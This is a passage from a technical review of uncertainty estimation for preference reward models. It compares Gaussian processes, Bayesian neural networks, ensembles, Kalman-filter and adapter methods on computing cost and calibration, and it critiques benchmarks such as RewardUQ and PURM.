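| 66 | Clearly better than random | Clearly better than random | Slightly ahead of the others |
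| 546 | Barely better than random | Clearly better than the Matérn GP | Best |
| 1,116 | No better than random | Not run because of the cost | Better than random |

Hirt and colleagues conclude that BNNs handle many inputs better. But they also state that the infinite-width BNN is a GP that differs from the other GP only in its kernel, so the best model in every row of the table is a GP. The infinite-width BNN cannot learn features, which suggests that its advantage came from a more suitable prior. The finite network's result is harder to interpret, since poor sampling could have worsened its performance.

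The length scale may explain part of the Matérn GP's failure. Two random points in a 1,116-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 are about 13.6 apart, give or take 0.2. With a length scale of 1, a Matérn kernel makes their values practically uncorrelated, so each trial provides almost no information about any other. A length scale of 10 would raise the correlation to about a third, which might have narrowed the gap. The study covers only one simulated system with linearised dynamics, so it is weak evidence about reward models, but it shows how much the kernel can matter within a single family.

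### Choosing a kernel and the uncertain weights

A Bayesian linear head on a language model is a GP whose kernel comes from the embedding. In *RewardUQ*, the linear head did better with a reward-tuned base model because the kernel changed, not the inference method. Treating adapter weights as uncertain too would change the kernel again by adding their gradients as features. In these cases, choosing between a GP and a BNN means choosing the features or kernel and which weights to treat as uncertain.

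Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks differ more when the distribution over a finite network's hidden weights extends well beyond one trained solution. HMC is meant to sample from such a distribution, and a deep ensemble can approximate one. Two networks drawn from it can rely on different features and treat different options as similar. A GP with one fixed kernel cannot represent this variation.

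## What training and uncertainty estimates cost

The time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, which is why Gaussian processes have a reputation for being slow. A reward model also takes time to update when a new comparison arrives and to compute an error bar for a new pair, and it needs memory to store the numbers used to calculate error bars. A method can do well on one of these four measures and badly on another. For example, dropout adds almost no computation to training but needs many passes through the network for each estimate.

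The table shows roughly how each computing requirement grows, ignoring constant factors. Here n is the number of comparisons, b the number in a training batch, d the number of features in an embedding, M the number of inducing points in a sparse GP (explained below), K the number of ensemble members and S the number of random draws. A pass means running one option through the whole network.

| Method | Fitting | Update after one comparison | One uncertainty estimate | Extra memory |
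|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GP | n³, repeated | n² if the curvatures stay fixed, otherwise n³ | n² | n² |
| Sparse GP | bM² + b²M + M³ per batch | A few more batches | M² | M² |
| Bayesian linear head | nd² + d³ | d² if the curvatures stay fixed | One pass, then d² | d² |
| Ensemble | K training runs | K rounds of further training | K passes | K − 1 more networks |
| Dropout | One training run | Further training | S passes | None |
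| Laplace-LoRA | One training run, then the curvature | Further training, then the curvature again | One forward and one backward pass | Curvature matrices for each adapted layer |
| Monte Carlo sampling of all weights | Thousands of gradients over all n comparisons | More sampling over all n + 1 | S passes | S networks |

Ensembles take less compute when their members share most of a network, and *RewardUQ* lists several studies that trained only small heads or low-rank adapters for this reason. Five heads on a shared embedding need one pass through the language model, while five adapters need five because an adapter in an early layer changes everything the network computes after it.

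The number of draws matters because a standard deviation estimated from a few draws is uncertain. If the sampled rewards are Gaussian, the estimate is typically off by about a third with 5 draws, a quarter with 10 and 7% with 100. A GP or a linear head avoids this error by computing the standard deviation from a formula.

### A full GP on 62,000 comparisons

If a full GP has one matrix row for each of UltraFeedback's 62,000 comparisons, the matrix has 3.8 billion entries and takes about 31 GB in double precision (eight bytes per number). Chu and Ghahramani's matrix has one row for each distinct option, so if every answer appears only once, it has 124,000 rows and takes about 123 GB.

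Each Newton step of the Laplace fit has to factorise this matrix. For the smaller version, that takes n³/3 operations, or about 8 × 10¹³, which a server that does 10¹² double-precision operations per second would finish in about 80 seconds. Computing the embeddings takes far more operations. A language model needs about two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 10¹⁸ operations to embed 124,000 answers of 500 tokens each. That is about 12,000 times as many as one factorisation. Graphics cards do this lower-precision arithmetic much faster, but a team with enough computing power for the embeddings can usually do one factorisation too.

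Memory becomes a problem sooner. A straightforward program keeps both the kernel matrix and its factor, which doubles the 31 GB. With 273,000 comparisons, one copy of the matrix takes about 600 GB, more than most servers have. Single precision would halve these figures. Iterative solvers can recompute the matrix entries as needed instead of storing them, but this takes more time.

Fitting also requires a new factorisation at every Newton step, because the curvatures change each time. If a fit takes ten steps and the search for a length scale and noise level tries a hundred settings, the search needs a thousand factorisations, or about 22 hours on the same server. Adding a comparison can take much less computation, because extending the old factor by one row takes about 4 × 10⁹ operations. The result is only approximate until the curvatures are recomputed.

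| | 62,000 comparisons | 273,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Full GP, one row per option | 123 GB | 2.4 TB |
| Full GP, one row per comparison | 31 GB | 596 GB |
| Linear head, 4,096 features | 134 MB | 134 MB |
| Sparse GP, 500 inducing points | 2 MB | 2 MB |

The linear head gives the same posterior as a full GP with a linear kernel, so using its small matrix adds no further approximation. Adding up the contributions of 62,000 comparisons takes about 10¹² operations, and factorising the result takes about 2 × 10¹⁰. Each error bar then takes about 17 million operations, which is negligible compared with the pass that produces the embedding. A GP with a bell-shaped kernel cannot be reduced exactly to a small matrix in this way.

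These computing demands don't matter for small problems. For a robot that has learned from 100 comparisons of 200 different trajectories, the matrix takes up 320 KB and each factorisation takes under 3 million operations. If the options repeat, even thousands of comparisons take little computation, because Chu and Ghahramani's matrix has one row per option. With 100 options, there are 4,950 possible pairs but only 100 rows.

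### Inducing points

A sparse GP summarises the reward function by its values at M chosen inputs, called inducing points, where M is much smaller than the number of options. Let μ and Σ be the posterior mean and covariance of the rewards at these points, K_M their prior covariance matrix and k_M(x) the kernel values between them and an option x. The reward of x then has mean and variance

k_M(x)ᵀ K_M⁻¹ μ and k(x, x) − k_M(x)ᵀ K_M⁻¹ (K_M − Σ) K_M⁻¹ k_M(x).

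Once the model has μ and Σ, it no longer needs the comparisons. Earlier sparse methods still went through all the data at every update, with a cost that grew in proportion to NM² for N data points. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, removed this dependence with stochastic variational inference, which updates μ and Σ from a random batch of comparisons at each step. The precision matrix, for example, changes as

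Σ⁻¹ ← (1 − ρ) Σ⁻¹ + ρ (K_M⁻¹ + (n/b) × information in the batch).

The factor n/b scales the batch up to the size of the whole data set. The step size ρ shrinks over time so the random differences between batches average out. Simpson and Gurevych replace the probit curve with a straight line at the current estimate and treat each choice as a measurement with Gaussian noise, which keeps everything Gaussian.

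They used batches of 200 comparisons and 500 inducing points for the task with the most features. With those settings, one pass through 62,000 comparisons would take about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations, not counting those needed to compute the kernel values. That is less than a thousandth of the operations in one full factorisation. The saving shrinks quickly as M grows, because of the M³ term. With 5,000 inducing points, one pass takes about 4 × 10¹³ operations, half as many as the full factorisation, and the main remaining benefit is that the matrix takes 200 MB instead of 31 GB.

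Inducing points also limit what the model can learn about each option. Suppose only one inducing point is close to an option, and their rewards have a prior correlation of 0.9. Even if the comparisons determined the reward at the inducing point exactly, the option's reward would keep 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of its prior variance, however many comparisons included that option. With a correlation of 0.5, it would keep 75%. This keeps the error bars wide where the inducing points summarize the rewards poorly, but an algorithm that asks about the most uncertain options could waste questions on uncertainty that no answer can remove.

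### Preference GPs for crowds

Simpson and Gurevych wanted to learn the preferences of thousands of people at once. Their model gives person j the reward function

r(x, j) = t(x) + Σ_c v_c(x) w_c(j).

Here t is a consensus reward that everyone shares, each v_c is a pattern of taste, and w_c(j) is how strongly person j follows it. t, v_c and w_c all have GP priors. Two people can therefore share a taste for one kind of option and differ about another, and someone who has answered only a few questions still benefits from the answers of people with similar tastes.

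They tested it on preferences for sushi and on judgements of which of two arguments from online debates was more convincing.

| | Sushi | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5,000 | 1,442 |
| Options | 100 | 1,052 |
| Training comparisons | 50,000 | 16,398 |
| Accuracy on individuals, one shared reward | 65% | 71% |
| Accuracy on individuals, crowd model | 76% | 72% |

On the sushi data, the single shared reward took one minute to fit on a 12-core server and the crowd model took 30 minutes. Fitting a separate GP for each person also took 30 minutes and reached 75% accuracy, so most of the improvement came from treating people separately rather than from sharing information between them. Each test on the arguments held out the texts on one side of a debate and trained the models on everything else, including the opposing side. The crowd model predicted the consensus on the held-out texts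 with 79% accuracy, compared with 77% for the shared reward.

Simpson and Gurevych found that inducing points did not reduce accuracy. On a smaller sushi data set, the crowd model scored 84% with or without them, but this was an easy test because the data covered only 10 kinds of sushi and 100 people. The argument data provide better evidence. As the number of inducing points increased, accuracy levelled off while run time kept rising. Run time grew only slightly with the number of arguments or comparisons.

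Neither data set needs a sparse GP to learn a single shared reward. A full GP would require a matrix with 100 rows for the sushi and 1,052 rows, or 9 MB, for the arguments. The matrices become large when each person has a separate reward for each option. The 50,000 sushi comparisons involve up to 100,000 person-option pairs, and a full matrix over those would take 80 GB. Language-model data sets can also require large matrices, even with one shared reward, because nearly every answer is new.

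The short run times also depend on how Simpson and Gurevych chose the length scales. They based them on the median distance between options instead of maximising the marginal likelihood, which they left to future work. On the arguments, which had 32,310 features each, they had to multiply this value by a large constant that they picked by training accuracy. A fair comparison with a fully tuned GP would have to include the time spent tuning both.

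### A Kalman filter over network weights

Updating a neural network can also take little computation if its posterior covers only a few directions in weight space. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, by Yutai Zhou and Erdem Bıyık, introduces PreferenceEKF, which combines this idea with an extended Kalman filter. Engineers use such filters to track a moving object from noisy measurements, keeping a Gaussian belief about its position and correcting that belief after each measurement. In PreferenceEKF, the network's weights take the place of the position, and each human choice is a measurement.

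The method writes the weights as

w = w* + Az,

where z has 200 entries and A turns them into a change in every weight. To find w* and A, Zhou and Bıyık train the network on eight comparisons for 420 steps. They discard the first 20 steps and save the weights at every other step after that, which gives 200 snapshots. The last weights become w*, and a singular value decomposition of the snapshots gives the 200 directions in A. Random directions also work, and matched or beat this construction when the subspace was large enough.

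The belief about z is a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. When someone compares trajectories a and b, let p be the predicted probability that they choose a, and let g be the gradient of the reward difference with respect to z. The slope of p is then h = p(1 − p)g. With y = 1 if the person chooses a and y = 0 otherwise, the update for a single predicted probability is

Σ ← Σ + uI

q = hᵀΣh + v

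μ ← μ + Σh(y − p)/q

Σ ← Σ − Σhhᵀ Σ/q.

The term u, set to 0.0001, lets the weights drift a little between comparisons, and v, set to 0.07, is the assumed noise variance of a choice. Dividing by q makes the correction smaller when the choice is noisy. After the update, the filter can discard the comparison. The covariance takes 320 KB, and one update takes on the order of 40,000 operations, plus computing the gradients. Zhou and Bıyık repeat the linearisation five times for each comparison to improve the fit.

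The noise setting v strongly affects the error bars. A choice with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds. With v at 0.07, the filter gives an even comparison the weight of about 3.6 comparisons. The table shows the filter's results on the one-comparison example used earlier for linear heads, with a prior variance of 1 and a reward difference equal to the single weight.

| Method | Mean | Variance |
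|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Filter, v = 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Filter, v = 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Filter, v = 0.07, five linearisations | 0.87 | 0.62 |

With the correct variance, the filter is close to exact. With a variance of 0.07, it moves the mean more than twice as far as it should. For clear-cut pairs, where p is above about 0.92 or below about 0.08, it moves the mean too little. If the filter predicts a 1% chance that the person will choose an option, and they choose it, the push on the weights is about a seventh as strong as under Bradley-Terry. A careless click therefore does less harm, but the filter is also slower to correct a prediction that is confident but wrong.

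Zhou and Bıyık describe 0.07 as an allowance for mislabelled comparisons. They chose it, u and the prior variance by a search, and report that performance is sensitive to all three. With a wide prior and little noise, for example, the fit improved over the first few questions and then steadily got worse. The error bars therefore depend on this tuning as well as on the comparisons.

### How PreferenceEKF performed

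The main experiments covered 12 simulated control tasks with walking robots, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. The reward networks had two hidden layers of 64 units. Each run began with the eight warm-up comparisons, followed by 60 questions about trajectory segments of 50 time steps. A program answered them using the task's true reward and Bradley-Terry noise, so roughly 5–15% of the answers favoured the worse segment. Zhou and Bıyık compared PreferenceEKF with a five-network ensemble, dropout, a Laplace approximation and Monte Carlo sampling of the last layer.

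When the methods chose their own questions, PreferenceEKF took an average of 12 minutes, Laplace 355 and last-layer sampling 780. Zhou and Bıyık report that PreferenceEKF was roughly 5 times faster than the ensemble and more than 40 times faster than last-layer sampling. After each question, PreferenceEKF learned only from the newest comparison, while the other methods went back over all the comparisons.

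The arithmetic doesn't fully explain why last-layer sampling takes so much longer. Only 64 weights in the last layer affect the comparisons, and there are at most 68 comparisons. Once the hidden features are stored, a gradient takes under 20,000 operations, so even 100,000 gradients should take seconds. The software, which sets up a new objective for the sampler after each question, probably accounts for much of the 780 minutes.

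In a separate test, Zhou and Bıyık limited every method to the filter's computing budget and five sets of weights. Under these limits, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace failed to converge, while last-layer sampling still fitted well. This test is fairer on compute, but it stopped the methods that rely on gradient descent long before they would normally finish.

Zhou and Bıyık measured accuracy by the average log-likelihood of 3,000 test comparisons, where a 50–50 prediction scores −0.69 and a perfect one scores 0. They summarised each run by the area under its learning curve. PreferenceEKF did clearly better than the ensemble, dropout and Laplace, but its lead over last-layer sampling was small and not statistically significant. It was well ahead of the other methods before asking any questions, which may mean that the other methods had overfitted the eight warm-up comparisons. Choosing questions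 by expected information gain instead of at random improved PreferenceEKF's score only slightly, and that difference was not significant either.

A smaller test with three random seeds varied the number of networks used for each prediction.

| Draws or ensemble members | PreferenceEKF | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.22 | −0.52 | −0.77 |
| 30 | −0.27 | −0.46 | −0.70 |
| 100 | −0.26 | −0.31 | −0.72 |
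| 150 | −0.22 | −0.37 | −0.63 |

PreferenceEKF did as well with 5 draws as with 150, so its lead over the ensemble does not depend on having more draws. The ensemble improved with more members and came close to PreferenceEKF at 100. Its poor results in the main experiments may therefore be partly due to having only five members, but training 100 takes 20 times as much computation.

The main calibration test used one walking task and three seeds. PreferenceEKF had the lowest expected calibration error, and only the ensemble with active query selection had a better Brier score. Both are standard measures of how well predicted probabilities match outcomes. This is too little data to rank the methods reliably, although PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling also looked better calibrated in diagrams covering all 12 tasks.

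Zhou and Bıyık trained control policies on the rewards learned by all five methods and found that better likelihoods did not lead to better policies. The policies performed about equally well across methods, and as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. On recordings from real robot arms doing three tasks, PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling did best, but the preferred trajectories were chosen from records of task success, not from people's preferences.

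The results were weakest on human labels, which crowd workers had given for the same 12 tasks. No method reached a good log-likelihood, and none did better by choosing its own questions. Zhou and Bıyık suggest that the workers had different preferences, which one Gaussian around one reward function cannot represent. This is plausible, but they did not test it against other explanations, such as workers making more mistakes or judging by something other than the task's reward. One way to check would be to fit a model with separate rewards for each person, like Simpson and Gurevych's.

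### Larger networks

For tasks with camera images, Zhou and Bıyık first fine-tuned an image network on 150 comparisons, then froze it and ran the filter on 500 directions in the weights of a small network on top. PreferenceEKF did about as well as the ensemble. They say they used embeddings because the computation for an update grows with the cube of the observation's size. But the observation in the filter is the person's choice, and the update above only divides by the single number q. Larger images make the gradients slower to compute, but they should not cause cubic growth.

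Zhou and Bıyık are unsure whether the method will work for reward models the size of large language models. Memory is one obstacle, because the matrix A holds one number for every weight and direction, so 200 directions take as much space as 200 copies of the network. For a network with about 5,000 weights, that is only a few megabytes. For 8 billion weights at two bytes each, it is 3.2 TB, compared with 80 GB for a five-network ensemble. A program could regenerate random directions instead of storing them, or use the filter only on a low-rank adapter. With two million adapter weights at four bytes each, A would take 1.6 GB. The experiments used small networks, so they don't show whether 200 directions would be enough for such a large model.

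### Bayesian adapters

Most published compute figures for Bayesian language models come from low-rank adapters tested on multiple-choice questions instead of comparisons. These figures should apply fairly well to reward models, since most of the computation is running the same language model.

*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) reports that BLoB's variances make an adapter about 40% larger, while ScalaBL adds only two parameters per layer for each unit of rank. With a rank of 8 and an embedding of 3,584 features, BLoB adds 28,672 parameters per layer and ScalaBL adds 16. For a model with 7 billion weights, ScalaBL adds about 1,000 parameters in total. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues also applied ScalaBL to a model with 32 billion weights, whereas earlier work had stopped at 7 billion.

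BLoB's extra parameters take little memory compared with the language model, although they have been described as a possible memory bottleneck. For a model with 57 adapted layers, BLoB adds about 1.6 million parameters. Together with their gradients and the two running averages that the optimiser keeps, these take about 26 MB. The language model's 7 billion frozen weights take 14 GB at two bytes each.

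The later benchmark *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* supports this. Samplawski and colleagues measured memory and speed on models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Peak memory was nearly the same for almost every method, since the methods that draw samples process them one at a time. The exception was Laplace-LoRA, which used an extreme amount of memory that grew much faster with model size. It adds no trained parameters, but it stores curvature matrices and must backpropagate through the model to calculate each error bar.

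The bigger drawback of the other methods is the time they take. BLoB, ScalaBL, dropout and ensembles all used ten passes per prediction, so they were much slower than an ordinary adapter, and none was much faster than the rest. Laplace-LoRA does not sample weights, but it was still slower than an ordinary adapter. A typical training run was quick by comparison, taking about 5 to 20 minutes on one graphics card.

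Whether ten passes take too long depends on how the reward model is used. A robot that asks a person a question every half minute has plenty of time between questions. But picking the best of 500 chatbot answers with ten draws takes 5,000 passes through the language model with a Bayesian adapter and 500 with a Bayesian linear head.

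## How well the stated probabilities match human choices

The extra passes that an ensemble or a Bayesian adapter needs are worthwhile only if they improve the probabilities. The basic test is calibration. For example, people should choose option a in about 70% of the comparisons where the model gives it a 70% chance.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies of human choices. An evaluator sorts the predictions by probability into bins, often ten, and finds the gap in each bin between the average predicted probability and the share of comparisons that option a won. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability that a wins, and y is 1 if a won and 0 if it lost. The log score is the average logarithm of the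 probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. Lower values are better for ECE and the Brier score, and higher values are better for the log score.

Suppose people choose a over b 70% of the time, and a model makes the same forecast every time.

| Forecast for a | Average probability given to the recorded choice | Brier score | Log score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.20 |
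| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.30 |

Scoring forecasts by the average probability they give to the recorded choice favours overconfidence. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 1.0 scores higher on average than a forecast of 0.7. The Brier and log scores are proper, meaning that the true probability gets the best expected score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses this property to train language models that state their confidence. Its training reward combines correctness with a Brier term, and for any given answer, stating the true chance of being right maximises the expected reward.

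A low ECE alone doesn't show that a model is useful. Suppose option a wins 90% of the time in half of the pairs and 50% of the time in the other half. A model that predicts 70% for every pair has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.21. A model that predicts 90% for the first half and 50% for the second also has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is 0.17.

### When the winner always comes first

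Preference data sets usually list the winner first, which can spoil the ECE calculation. Shen, Sharma and Qin point out in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) that if p is always the probability of the recorded winner, only a model that gives every winner a probability of 1 can reach zero error. In the example above, the true forecast of 0.7 then has an ECE of 0.42, while a forecast of 1.0 has an ECE of 0.30. Each value is one minus the average probability in the table, so ECE has become the improper score. *RewardUQ* avoids this by counting every comparison in both orders. A model that assigns 50% to every pair then has an ECE of exactly zero, which is another reason to report a proper score as well.

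*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports calibration errors of 0.48 to 0.50 for ensembles with about 70% accuracy. With the usual calculation, such a model would have to be badly miscalibrated in almost every bin. The numbers might instead come from the mistake of always listing the winner first when calculating the error. A model that gives winners an average probability of 52% would then have an error of 0.48.

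Calibration can also improve without the model learning anything more about people's preferences. Shen, Sharma and Qin found that adding label noise to UltraFeedback lowered the calibration error on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. This is probably because noise makes the model less confident. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, an option that people choose 95% of the time wins only 77% of the recorded comparisons. Training on these labels can therefore offset overconfidence on new data.

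### Calibrated choices without epistemic uncertainty

An ordinary reward model, with one fitted value per weight, can have well-calibrated choice probabilities. Suppose such a model is overconfident, and people choose the options it gives a 90% probability only 75% of the time. Halving every reward difference turns 90% into 75%, and a team can choose this scaling factor using comparisons held out from training. The corrected model still cannot represent epistemic uncertainty.

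A model's 70% forecasts can be calibrated in two different situations. In the first, for each pair, 70% of people choose a and 30% choose the other option. In the second, people all agree about each pair and prefer a in 70% of the pairs, but the model can't distinguish those pairs from the rest.

*RewardUQ* splits the variance of a choice into an epistemic part, which is the variance of the choice probability p across the posterior, and an aleatoric part, which is the average of p(1 − p). The total is 0.21 in both groups, but it is all aleatoric in the first and all epistemic in the second.

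No score based on one choice per pair can separate these cases. Two choices per pair are enough, because the chance that two people both choose a is 49% in the first group and 70% in the second. A test of epistemic uncertainty therefore needs repeated judgements or pairs whose true choice probabilities are known, and most reward-model benchmarks have neither. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* leaves the evaluation of joint predictions to future work.

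### An early test with known probabilities

Gleave and Irving (2022) found this gap between the two kinds of uncertainty in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They trained ensembles on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, using language models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each member started from the same pretrained model with a new random final layer, then trained on its own random half of the data.

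The ensembles' choice probabilities were well calibrated, and calibration improved with larger models and more data. Gleave and Irving also tested the ensembles' estimates of epistemic uncertainty. They trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and used its probabilities to generate new labels, so they knew the true choice probabilities. They could then check whether ensemble members disagreed more on pairs where the ensemble's probabilities were further from the true ones. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the highest value they found.

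They concluded that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were poor, and suspected that its members were too similar because they were all fine-tuned from one pretrained model. In a separate test on human labels, they used the ensemble to choose 4,096 comparisons for training. Choosing pairs on which the members disagreed worked no better than choosing at random.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because even perfect error bars don't predict individual errors well. If each error were drawn from a Gaussian with exactly the stated variance, and about two thirds of the stated variances were within a factor of 2.7 of the median, the rank correlation between variance and squared error would be only about 0.45. The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the error bars, since making them all ten times narrower would leave it unchanged.

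Later work has tried to make ensemble members less similar. Zhai and colleagues add a training term that makes their adapters more diverse, and the ensembles in *RewardUQ* use a penalty that keeps each member close to its own random starting weights. Later studies also use much larger models, some already tuned on preferences. But *RewardUQ* tests its intervals against recorded choices, not the known choice probabilities that Gleave and Irving used in their most informative test.

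### The RewardUQ benchmark

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compares four methods of estimating uncertainty in language-model rewards.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate | Largest base model |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of small heads | 20 two-layer networks on a shared embedding | 32 billion parameters |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 low-rank adapters | 4 billion |
| Dropout with DPO | 20 random dropout patterns | 4 billion |
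| Bayesian linear head | Laplace approximation over the last layer | 32 billion |

*RewardUQ* used base models from two families. The Qwen3 models are general-purpose language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models are versions of Qwen3, with up to 8 billion parameters, that Skywork had already tuned as reward models. *RewardUQ* chose each method's settings on UltraFeedback, trained on UltraFeedback and two other data sets (Skywork's, with 77,000 comparisons, and Tulu 3's, with 273,000), and evaluated everything on RewardBench.

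The linear head did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads did better on UltraFeedback. The size of the base model and whether it was already a reward model mattered more than the choice of method. Gains shrank as models grew, which the team attributes to overconfidence in larger models.

The ranking behind these findings depends on a score that the team designed. It calls a prediction confident if the intervals for the two rewards don't overlap. Let w be the share of comparisons that the model gets right, C the share that it gets right confidently and E the share that it gets wrong confidently. The score is then

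C / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − E / (1 − w + 0.2w).

This score can favour a model with no uncertainty estimate. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and is confident in half of its correct predictions and a quarter of its errors. Its confidence is informative, since 89% of its confident predictions are right, and it scores 0.34. If every interval shrank to zero width, all predictions would count as confident and the score would rise to 0.40. The team acknowledges that the score involves trade-offs, and this example suggests that its rankings may partly reflect accuracy.

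Expected calibration error (ECE) was similar across methods and mostly below 0.10. Smaller models gave many predictions close to 50%, and their predictions further from 50% were slightly overconfident. ECE doesn't test the uncertainty estimates here, because the benchmark calculates each choice probability from the mean rewards alone.

A second measure does test the intervals. *RewardUQ* turns each pair of reward intervals into a lower and an upper bound on the choice probability, then sorts the comparisons into bins by lower bound. A bin adds to the error only if its average lower bound exceeds the share of comparisons won. Each comparison is counted in both orders, so the error for upper bounds is the same. The error was mostly below 0.04 but rose sharply for the ensemble of small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

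The bound error is easy to keep low, since an interval from 0% to 100% never adds to it. Mistakes can also cancel within a bin. Suppose two pairs both have a lower bound of 60%, and their true choice probabilities are 30% and 90%. The average is 60%, so the measured error is zero, even though the first pair's true probability is below its interval.

### Intervals for reward differences

The benchmark's intervals are also too wide because, as in the earlier linear-head example, they combine a separate interval for each reward without accounting for the uncertainty the two rewards share. If each reward has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.95, the standard deviation of their difference is only √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32.

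Suppose the mean rewards of two responses differ by 1. Combining their one-standard-deviation intervals gives a difference between −1 and 3, or choice probabilities from 27% to 95%. The correct one-standard-deviation interval runs from 0.68 to 1.32, or from 66% to 79%. The benchmark's rule for ensembles of small heads and dropout uses two standard deviations, so it would count the model as confident only if the means differed by more than 4. A correct two-standard-deviation interval for the difference would exclude zero once the means differed by more than 0.63.

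The combined interval is never narrower than the correct one, so a low bound error is easier to achieve. Shrinking all the intervals by one factor wouldn't fix this, because the correlation varies from pair to pair. Two answers share almost all of their uncertainty when they are nearly identical, but may share little when they are very different. An ensemble can avoid the problem by computing the reward difference within each member and taking the standard deviation across members. A linear head can use the formula for the variance of a difference. Neither method needs another pass through the language model.

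### Reward models with a learned variance

Some reward models output both a reward and a variance for each answer. The variance describes how much people's choices vary, although it looks like an error bar on the reward.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, present one such model, called PURM. Its network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer. The predicted choice probability is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over random rewards:

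P(a ≻ b) = E[σ(z)], where z is Gaussian with mean μ_a − μ_b and variance s_a² + s_b².

Training finds the single set of weights that makes the recorded choices most likely. If 70% of people choose a, the same μ and s fit equally well after ten comparisons or ten thousand, so the fitted variance doesn't measure how much evidence there is.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues' own experiment fits this reading. They reversed a growing share of the training labels and found that PURM's uncertainty rose until half were reversed, then fell. A measure of aleatoric uncertainty should behave this way, because reversing every label makes the data consistent again, with the opposite preference. Neither a five-member ensemble nor another multi-head model showed this pattern.

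They also argue that PURM detects epistemic uncertainty, because it was more uncertain about mathematics, legal, Chinese and Japanese data than about ordinary chat. However, their uncertainty measure is not s itself. It is the average overlap between an answer's reward distribution and those of other answers. For two answers with the same s, the overlap is

exp(−(μ_a − μ_b)² / (8s²)).

The overlap is 1 if the means are equal and 0.32 if they differ by three standard deviations. Legal answers could therefore seem uncertain just because the model gives them all similar rewards. An answer with an unusually high reward would seem certain, even if it resembled nothing in the training data. The experiment doesn't separate these effects from a real response to unfamiliar text. Nothing in the training objective increases s where the model has no data.

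*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, from May 2026, removes the ambiguity of scale described earlier by adding two yes-or-no labels per answer, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If an answer has an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding 1, its quality must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. If the first chance is 98% instead, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 0.5, so people agree more about this answer.

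The variance in this model is meant to capture disagreement between annotators, and the training data include the share of annotators who chose each answer. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the estimated variance converges to the true variance as data accumulate, whereas epistemic uncertainty would shrink towards zero. The threshold labels in the experiments came from other reward models or language-model judges, so the measured disagreement can also include the quirks of those models.

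A learned variance can still show which answers people disagree about. In an ensemble of such models, the average variance could represent aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between members' reward differences could represent epistemic uncertainty.

### Evidence on Gaussian processes

Most of the evidence on Gaussian processes is about how closely an approximation matches the exact posterior. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* compares the Laplace approximation with the exact posterior on a simulated reward with one input variable. With the same kernel settings for both, the approximation heavily underestimated the posterior's mean and spread at one of the input values. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* found that expectation propagation was also inaccurate in a test with 45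 simulated comparisons between 25 points, because the posterior was strongly skewed. For classification, a related problem, *Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (2020) found that expectation propagation usually covered the exact posterior better than Laplace did.

These are illustrations on small problems, and newer studies often don't compare approximations. *DT-PBO* (2025), which proposes a tree-based alternative to preference GPs, uses the Laplace approximation for its GP and leaves other approximations to future research.

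Even an exact posterior is calibrated only if the model's assumptions are right. In the earlier single-comparison example, the exact GP predicts that people will repeat their choice with probability 67%, assuming that reward differences have a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 3, they will repeat it 86% of the time, and if it is 0.3, only 53% of the time. The Laplace approximation changed the 67% prediction by only 1.4 percentage points. The model can learn the right scale from the data if there are many comparisons, but when there are few, a poor prior may harm calibration much more than a poor approximation.

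There is too little evidence from human choices to tell whether Gaussian processes or Bayesian neural networks are better calibrated. Simpson and Gurevych's sparse GPs predicted which debate arguments people found more convincing, but the accuracies reported above measure only how often the model picked the right argument. A model that always gives the more convincing argument a 51% probability has the same accuracy as one that always gives it 99%. Small neural reward models are hardly better tested, because PreferenceEKF's good calibration result came from one simulated task.

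### Unfamiliar inputs

Gaussian processes (GPs) and Bayesian neural networks make different predictions about options far from their data. Suppose a GP has a Gaussian kernel and the reward of one option is known exactly. Another option keeps 63% of its prior variance if it is one length scale away, and 98% if it is two. If two options are far from the data and from each other, the GP gives each a nearly 50% chance of being preferred, with wide error bars.

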